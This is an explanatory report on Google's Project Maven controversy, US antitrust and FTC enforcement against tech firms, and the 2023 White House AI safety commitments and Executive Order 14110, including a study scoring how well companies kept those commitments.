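- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and anything else with the principal purpose of injuring people or directly helping others to do so;
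- surveillance tools that break internationally accepted norms;
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

Google also said it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, and Google promised something narrower. The principles might not have excluded Maven. The software's immediate purpose was to label objects in video, and whether its "principal purpose" was to facilitate injury depends on how much weight one gives to the strikes that might follow. Google would decide such questions through internal reviews. It also said it would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom product, which made it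 easier to justify selling ordinary computing power to a military contractor. Google's reviewers approved the firm that took over its Maven work.

In July 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that some employees worried that Google was still reaching military customers indirectly, by supporting other companies that sold AI to the Pentagon and law enforcement.

### Withdrawal from JEDI

Google had hoped to win a larger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI. The Pentagon planned to pay a single company up to $10 billion over ten years to provide cloud computing across the department. Google withdrew from the competition on October 8, 2018.

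A Google spokesperson said the company "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond the government certifications it held, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Google had provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security. Firstpost noted that Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

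The principles may not have been the deciding factor, because Google would have struggled to win without the necessary certifications. It also objected to the Pentagon's plan to use only one supplier. Google said it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if several companies could have shared the contract, according to Bloomberg's report, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018). This suggests that Google did not believe its principles ruled out the whole project. The principles could still have mattered, because a sole supplier would have had to support whatever the Pentagon chose to run on its cloud, while a company with a share of the work might have been able to avoid some uses.

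Google was trying to repair its relationship with the Pentagon at the time. Data Center Dynamics reported that Pichai had secretly visited in late September. According to Edwards (2018), Black told an interviewer that Google was "heavily pursuing" contracts that allowed several cloud suppliers.

### Why employees had leverage

The threat to recruitment was greater than the loss of a dozen employees, which could not have disrupted a company of Google's size. Few people could build advanced machine-learning systems in 2018, and they could easily find work at a rival. If even a small share of them had refused to join Google because of Maven, the company could have lost more than the contract was worth.

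Google's culture also made it easy for employees to organize. The company had encouraged them to speak out since its early days, and they could reach thousands of colleagues through internal mailing lists. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google later shut down many of these lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power.

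Google could afford to give up the money. Alphabet's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion, so the $15 million that Black expected from Maven equaled a little over an hour of revenue. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2% of the total. The loss was more serious for the cloud division, which was far behind Amazon and Microsoft in selling to the government.

The employees did not win every such dispute. In June 2020 more than 1,600 of them asked Google to stop selling to police departments, and the company refused, according to Fortune (2020).

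### A survey of AI professionals

The Maven protest gave the impression that AI experts in general did not want to work with the military. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested this in a survey. Their paper's title, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, comes from two respondents' reasons for and against taking Pentagon work.

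Researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six U.S. metropolitan areas between March and May 2020, and received 160 responses. The main question was how people felt about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. Of the 140 who answered it, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative.

The survey's respondents most often chose interesting problems as a benefit of Pentagon work, and they most often chose discomfort with how the military might use their work as a drawback. In their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good as a reason to accept such work, and 59% mentioned doing harm as a reason to refuse it.

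Aiken and colleagues then ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Two involved predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, two involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers in battle, and one involved office administration. Of those who read about American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those who read about headsets for American combat. Involving allies in the project made no significant difference.

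Only 21 people were in the disaster-relief group and 19 in the combat group, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 71 percentage points. The 4% response rate is a bigger problem, because people who ignored the survey may have had different views of the military. Removing references to national security from some invitations did not noticeably change the response rate, which is mildly reassuring.

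Few respondents said they would resign or protest publicly if their employer bid for a contract they disliked, and more said they would avoid the project. These results are compatible with what happened at Google, because a well-organized minority can still force a company to change course if the company has little to lose by giving in. CSET later compared the results with another survey and found that in both, most technology workers were willing to work on Pentagon projects.

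### Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir

Microsoft and Amazon were more willing than Google to defend military work. After Google dropped its bid for the JEDI contract in 2018, some Microsoft employees asked their company to do the same. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the people who defend the United States needed the company's support, and that by staying involved Microsoft could influence the military to use new technology responsibly. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, "this country is in trouble". Amazon had competed for the Maven work that went to Google, and its cloud service was already running part of the project.

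Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the military and intelligence agencies, gained the most from Google's departure. Cukor had used its software in Afghanistan and asked the company to build the display he had wanted from Google. Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyze the data as well as display it. It then spent about six months developing a prototype in competition with other organizations. The prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, Maven's detections and other intelligence on one screen.

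Palantir replaced Google mainly as the builder of Maven's display, while other firms supplied and maintained detection algorithms, so accounts that describe Palantir as simply taking over Google's contract are a little misleading. But the display became the center of the project, and one person who worked on Maven told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

### Whether refusal weakened the country

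Critics of the protest argued that Google had put the United States at a disadvantage by turning down U.S. military work. Google was among the world's leaders in AI, and Cukor had told technology executives in 2017 that the country was in an AI arms race. Google's refusal looked worse because the company was also planning a censored search engine for China.

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a U.S. drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military mistook an aid worker for a militant. The military had not used Maven in the strike. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the effort to use AI to analyze drone video had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delays.

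This is difficult to prove. The military continued to use Google's algorithms after the protest, and Apple's purchase of the firm that maintained them also caused an interruption. Software that recognizes cars and people might have drawn attention to bystanders, but it could not have shown the operators that the driver was an aid worker.

A Google engineer who had opposed Maven objected that people always claim military AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus thought this was too dismissive, because software can spot civilians whom analysts miss. But he accepted that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, since commanders who can find targets faster may also order more strikes. The protesters also thought it was wrong to help build technology for killing, regardless of how many deaths it caused or whether someone else would build it instead.

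The evidence for lasting damage to the country is weak. An analysis of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020, cited by Aiken and colleagues, found no systematic divide between Silicon Valley and Washington. The Pentagon lost time and a supplier it had particularly wanted, but it found replacements. By 2022, American forces were using Maven to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine. Because other suppliers were available, the protesters could remove Google from the project but could not stop it.

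### Google's return

The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, after Amazon challenged the award to Microsoft in court. It replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion that several companies would share. Google won a place on it in December 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Google had said in 2018 that it would compete for this kind of contract, so its return was not a complete reversal. The Pentagon had dropped the single-supplier plan that Google opposed, and Google's AI principles did not prohibit selling cloud services to the military. Those principles were in force when Google won the contract. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away* reported that Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 and agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models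 for classified work.

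## Regulators and antitrust suits: why companies guard what they tell agencies

Google could decline Pentagon contracts, but it had to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. Both can compel a company to produce internal records and then use them against it. They did this repeatedly to the largest technology companies after 2010, and in 2023 the FTC also demanded records from OpenAI. Executives who had watched these cases had good reason to worry about what their staff wrote down, even in documents no official had yet requested.

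### The FTC's order over Google Buzz

In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. According to the FTC's *Milking cookies* (2012), the agency accused Google of breaking its promise to use Gmail users' information only to provide email.

The resulting consent order became final in October 2011 and lasts 20 years. Google may not misrepresent how it handles personal information, and it needs users' consent before sharing their information with outsiders in new ways. It also had to create a comprehensive privacy program, which the FTC had never required of a company, according to Hunton's *Google settles FTC deceptive privacy practice charges regarding Google Buzz*. An independent auditor must assess the program every two years. The FTC received the first report and can request the later ones.

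The order exposed Google to fines for later violations. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek a penalty for each violation of an order, up to $16,000 at the time, according to *Google-FTC Settlement Demonstrates the Privacy Risks of Generating Buzz*. In 2012 the FTC alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with cookies or show them targeted ads, and had then done both. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law.

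Google's $22.5 million fine for tracking Safari users was the largest penalty the FTC had ever obtained for breaking one of its orders, but it was less than 0.05% of Google's revenue that year. At $16,000 per violation, the fine would cover about 1,400 violations, and Safari had millions of users. An FTC official told the Los Angeles Times that the agency would levy stiffer penalties for future violations (*Google hit with record $22.5-million fine for Safari tracking*). A Stanford University researcher had discovered the tracking, so the FTC did not have to rely on Google's auditors to find it.

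### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Facebook had been under a similar order since 2012. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated and concluded that Facebook had misled users about how much control they had over their information, for example by letting apps collect data about a user's friends. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, over 200 times Google's fine and about 9% of its own 2018 revenue.

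The new order, which also lasts 20 years, requires the company to produce much more information. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new product and write down its decisions. It must tell the FTC about incidents that affect 500 or more users, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify that the company is complying. A false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient on the company and its executives.

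In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order, in part because the independent assessor had found gaps in the privacy program of the company, by then called Meta. Meta contested the proposal. Meta was required to undergo the assessment, but the episode shows how a report meant to improve a company's practices can support a new case against it.

### The search case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance of internet search. Google was paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make its search engine the exclusive default on their browsers and devices. The payments exceeded $26 billion a year, according to the department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), and Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022.

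Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies. Search engines improve by learning what people type and which results they choose. Being the default search engine brings in more queries, which improve the results and attract more users and advertising. Google could then spend some of the revenue on its next default contracts. Mehta found that the contracts covered half of all U.S. searches, which deprived rivals of the data they needed to catch up. Google had nearly 90% of searches in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%.

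Google argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. It says Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience. Judge Mehta agreed that the search engine was excellent, but a company that wins a monopoly fairly can still break the law in how it defends that monopoly. The Justice Department also asks why Google would have paid so much for default positions that rivals had no chance of winning.

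Google's own records were among the strongest evidence. In 2020 its staff estimated that Google would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple devices if it lost the default position there, which made it harder to argue that users would switch back. Another internal study concluded that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. The government obtained these documents, which Google had not volunteered, using its power to demand records for an investigation or lawsuit.

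The court might have seen more if Google had kept its employees' chat messages. The company systematically destroyed them, including for several years after it had a legal duty to preserve them, and it trained employees "not to create 'bad' evidence", according to the Department of Justice's summary of Mehta's findings. Mehta did not punish Google for this because doing so would not have changed his ruling, but he warned that the company might be punished in a future case.

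### Data sharing and AI in the search remedies

In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, as long as the contracts were not exclusive and partners could change their default every year. He rejected a complete ban on these payments partly because it might hurt the companies that received them.

But he ordered Google to sell qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, along with some of the user data it uses to improve its results. Google must also supply them with search results and text ads for five years while they develop their own. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries, and the limit then falls. Recipients must meet privacy and security standards, and Google does not have to share data that comes mainly from its own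 engineering. The remedies last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

Generative AI played little part in the 2023 trial, but by 2025 Mehta considered it a potential threat to Google's dominance. He therefore applied the limits on exclusive contracts to Google's AI products and let AI companies qualify for the shared data if they planned to compete in search. A rival such as OpenAI could benefit. The court openly ordered Google to give valuable data to its competitors, whereas companies usually fear that an agency will leak their secrets.

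Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause on some of the remedies. The company said in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeal in February. They no longer seek a sale of Chrome but still want the ban on payments. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the existing order, and Google has accused officials of demanding more than Mehta intended.

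### The advertising case

The Justice Department and eight states brought a second case against Google in January 2023, over the software that places ads on websites. Publishers such as newspapers use a program called an ad server to manage their advertising space, and an exchange auctions that space to advertisers. Google owned the leading product of each kind. The government alleged that Google made publishers use its ad server, DFP, to get proper access to its exchange, AdX.

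The complaint quoted a Google executive who had asked colleagues whether there was a "deeper issue" with owning the platform, the exchange and a huge ad network, and who compared the arrangement to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange. This was a sensible question for an employee to raise, and it became one of the government's best-known pieces of evidence.

Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had "willfully engaged in a series of anticompetitive acts", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. She also criticized the company for failing to preserve chats and for misusing the confidentiality of conversations with lawyers, but did not need to decide whether to punish it for either.

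In September 2026 Brinkema declined to make Google sell AdX. Instead, AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both Google products must work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system. Google must also share data and stop favoring itself in auctions. During the remedies phase, Google agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

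The Justice Department called the ruling a significant victory. Vaheesan (2026) argued in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges had left Google with the tools it used to break the law. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. Federal officials have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Google has appealed in the advertising case too, and in September the department left open the possibility of its own appeal.

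The government's evidence can also help private plaintiffs. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a group of website publishers are suing Google in New York. In late October 2026 they cited the strength of the government's win in urging the judge not to delay the trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and courts can stop a company from disputing facts already decided against it. A company deciding what to tell one agency therefore has to consider everyone who might later sue it.

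### The FTC's AI inquiries

The FTC has two main ways to demand information from AI developers. It can investigate a particular company for breaking the law, or it can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order a group of companies to answer questions for a study. It does not need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing to begin a study, but it can use the answers in a later investigation.

| Inquiry | Companies | Main demands | Result |
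|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, July 2023 | OpenAI | Records on training data, data security, false statements about real people and risk checks before release | No public charges in the first two years |
| Study of AI partnerships, January 2024 | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Terms of the companies' deals, the reasons for them and their effects on competition | Staff report in January 2025 |
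| Study of companion chatbots, September 2025 | Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | How they test for harm to children, profit from users' attention and enforce age limits | No published findings by the end of 2025 |

The OpenAI investigation became public when the Washington Post obtained the FTC's 20-page demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was disappointing to see the request "start with a leak". The FTC asked how OpenAI assessed a model's risks before releasing it. A developer that tests carefully will have more records to hand over than one that hardly tests. Those records may show that the developer acted responsibly, but they may also show that it knew about a problem and released the model anyway.

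The partnership study examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to share in the developers' revenue and, in some cases, to influence their decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and make it harder for developers to switch suppliers. The staff kept many contract details confidential in the report, and the study itself did not force any company to change its deals.

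The chatbot study began after parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers who had used their chatbots. Within weeks OpenAI introduced parental controls, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The study may have sped up these changes, but the lawsuits and the publicity around them probably mattered at least as much.

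The risk of enforcement also depends on who is in power. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of the FTC's earlier AI investigations and orders to make sure they did not unduly burden innovation. That December, the FTC canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. But a company that shares records with a friendly administration cannot be sure the next one will ignore them.

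### What protects information given to an agency

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts often asked whether releasing the information was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, which companies could find hard to prove.

The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much each store received from the federal food stamp program. The court ruled 6 to 3 that the government could withhold the figures. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Justice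 Stephen Breyer, in partial dissent, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm.

The ruling gives AI developers considerable protection from competitors and journalists. It could cover the results of voluntary tests and compulsory filings, such as the reports on large training runs that the government began requiring in 2023. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

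Neither law keeps information within one agency. An official may often lawfully pass it to investigators, and Congress or a court can demand it. Test results held by NIST could therefore still reach an agency that can punish the company.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further for "cyber threat indicators", such as the signs of an attack or a security flaw. It protects companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing them. Federal, state and local agencies cannot use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them, but they can use it to develop new cybersecurity rules and to prosecute certain crimes. The shared information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

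An AI developer could probably use the act to report a software flaw that its model had discovered, or hackers' attempts to misuse the model. The act would not cover a finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and it probably would not cover a general assessment of a model's hacking ability. Many of the most sensitive results of AI testing therefore fall outside it.

The act has also become unreliable. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. A spending law in February 2026 extended it through September 30, 2026. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected, but anything they share after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the act again. A security team that needs to report an attack quickly may hesitate if its lawyers must first check whether the law still applies.

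### Fear of enforcement or something to hide

Companies often say they would tell the government more if they did not fear punishment, and the history of enforcement gives this some support. In 2008, while facing several legal and regulatory disputes, Google stopped saving most internal chat messages by default. The policy covered harmless conversations as well as damaging ones, which suggests that Google worried about how any casual remark might look in court.

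But Google kept deleting chats after it had a legal duty to preserve them, and ordinary caution does not excuse that. Judges later found that the company had been breaking antitrust law for more than a decade. If officials had agreed not to use its internal records, the violations would have been much harder to prove.

There is less evidence that agencies punish companies for being candid. A privacy group's complaint prompted the Buzz case, an outside researcher discovered the Safari tracking, and journalists exposed Cambridge Analytica. None of these cases began with a company volunteering information about itself.

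Uber is closer to an exception. It disclosed a 2014 data breach, as state laws required, and the FTC opened an investigation into its security. In November 2016 hackers told Uber about a second breach, in which they had taken data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC days before he learned of it. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

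Uber could have presented itself as a victim, since the hackers had committed the original crime. The investigation gave the company a reason to stay silent, but its silence also kept customers from learning that criminals had their data. Fear of enforcement can therefore overlap with a wish to hide wrongdoing.

Aviation shows one way to encourage honesty without excusing every violation. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA has received more than two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI testing office with no power to punish companies could collect reports as NASA does, but pilots also needed a promise of leniency from the agency that could fine them or suspend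 their licenses.

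## The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight public promises to the White House about how they would test, protect and explain their models. The promises were voluntary, and the White House could not punish a company that broke them. Three months later, President Joe Biden required companies to report on the largest models, a requirement that lasted until January 2025.

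### From ChatGPT to the White House

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking developers to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

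That same month, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies asked for a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity, and the government arranged one, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Executives asked for regulation but disagreed about what kind. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee on May 16 that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the license of any developer that broke safety standards. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Microsoft supported licensing. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave the rules to existing agencies,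 with technical guidance from NIST.

These positions matched the companies' interests fairly well. A company that already leads the field can get a license more easily than its competitors, and Google had more to fear from a new regulator than from NIST. OpenAI was also less welcoming of regulation that was close to becoming law. Altman said in May that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. TIME reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the act.

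### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their commitments on July 21, 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to:

1. test models for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
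3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report problems;
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

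Only the information-sharing commitment mentioned governments, and the companies agreed merely to "work toward" it. They promised to test for biological and cyber risks but could choose the outside experts themselves. They did not promise to give officials access to models, advance notice of releases or the power to delay them. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

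Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else already on the market. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Many of them did not make frontier models, so the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Apple joined in July 2024.

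The White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress did not pass a law covering those issues, so the temporary commitments had no clear end date.

The Federal Trade Commission had some power to enforce the promises. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that a company that broke a public promise could face a case for deceptive practices. The agency had used this power against Google over its Buzz social network. But it would have struggled to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" something or to protect children "generally".

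### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. One part reached the developers themselves. As the text in the Federal Register (2023) shows, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to describe:

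- their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws or copy itself.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information needed to judge whether American industry can support national defense. Willfully refusing such a demand is a crime. The July signatories had already promised to test their models and protect the weights, and now the largest developers had to tell officials how they did so. The reporting requirement did not authorize officials to test a model themselves or block its release.

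It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, unless the Commerce Department chose a different threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters, able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second, also had to report them. A cluster of exactly that speed would reach the main threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

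In practice it would take longer, because clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore applied mainly to the next generation of models.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, and proposed a permanent system that September in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to email the bureau about any large training run or cluster they planned in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau also enforces export controls, so developers would have been describing unreleased models to an office that could restrict their sales abroad.

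### Industry's objections and the revocation

Business groups objected mainly to how often companies would have to report and how the government would protect the information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the bureau had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, supported the order's aims but also raised concerns about the quarterly schedule.

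The complaint about workload was fairly weak. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of full-time work for one person. The estimate may have been too low, but these companies were spending tens of millions of dollars or more to train a single model.

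CCIA (2024), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, had a stronger point about security. It asked for a safer way to submit the information than email and for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The bureau had already promised to treat the reports as confidential, but hackers could still read emailed reports, and the Defense Production Act allows disclosure if the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defense.

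Others objected to the rule's design or legal basis. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Computing power is easy to measure before training starts but is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers can often get similar abilities from less computing as their methods improve. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), an advocacy group that favors limited government, wanted the bureau to withdraw the rule, which it called an abuse of a Korean War-era law.

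The bureau never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending companies' duty to report just as developers were starting to build models above the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A month later xAI released Grok 3, and Epoch AI estimated that its training had exceeded that threshold.

The Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's.

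### How researchers scored the promises

Trump's revocation did not cancel the 2023 commitments. Whether companies had kept them was already in dispute. On their first anniversary, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report some problems but excluded "jailbreaks", ways to get around a model's safeguards.

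Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed compliance much more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company scored one on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. They considered documents available by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

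Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. About half of the final scores were positive, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers agreed much more often than that, but they still had to make many debatable judgments.

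The average score was 52% according to the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings, and 53% according to another version. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The table below shows the results by commitment.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | Google | Microsoft |
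|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by staff and outsiders | 35% | 67% | 33% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% | 75% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report problems | 34% | 50% | 100% |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 100% | 75% |
| Help with society's major problems | 35% | 67% | 67% |

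Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Google and Amazon each earned one. Google said it limited access to staff who needed it, but the researchers found no published account of how it secured Gemini's weights during training or watched for disloyal employees. The text of the full paper lists Palantir among the eleven zeros, but a table gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

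The high average for identifying AI-generated content is misleading. Half of the companies did not make audio or image models, and the researchers gave them the points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the two-month head start explains little of the gap. The researchers suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Most of the July signatories were building frontier models, while September signatories like Adobe and Salesforce mainly sold other products. Inflection, which signed in July but scored 37%, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024.

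### How one indicator worked

The indicator most relevant to federal oversight was "information sharing with government". To earn the point, a company had to share non-public information about its models' risks, abilities or safeguards, mainly to improve safety and through a regular arrangement it had entered voluntarily. Testifying to the Senate did not count, because senators had initiated the contact and it was not ongoing.

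Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Both had signed agreements with the federal testing center in August 2024. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the center, but the researchers found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information.

Google scored zero because it mentioned conferences and other meetings with officials without saying whether it shared confidential information with them. Microsoft sold services to the government but did not describe a regular way of sharing safety information about its own models. The OpenAI models that Microsoft also sold did not count toward Microsoft's score.

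By this measure, 14 of the 16 companies had not shown that they kept the only promise involving the government. But the measure is stricter than the promise, since a company could "work toward" sharing information without a formal agreement. Google and Microsoft may also have given officials confidential test results in the mandatory survey of January 2024. The researchers could not have seen those answers, and probably would not have given a point for information the government had required.

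### Disclosure and conduct

The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Apart from their commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that every security indicator had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

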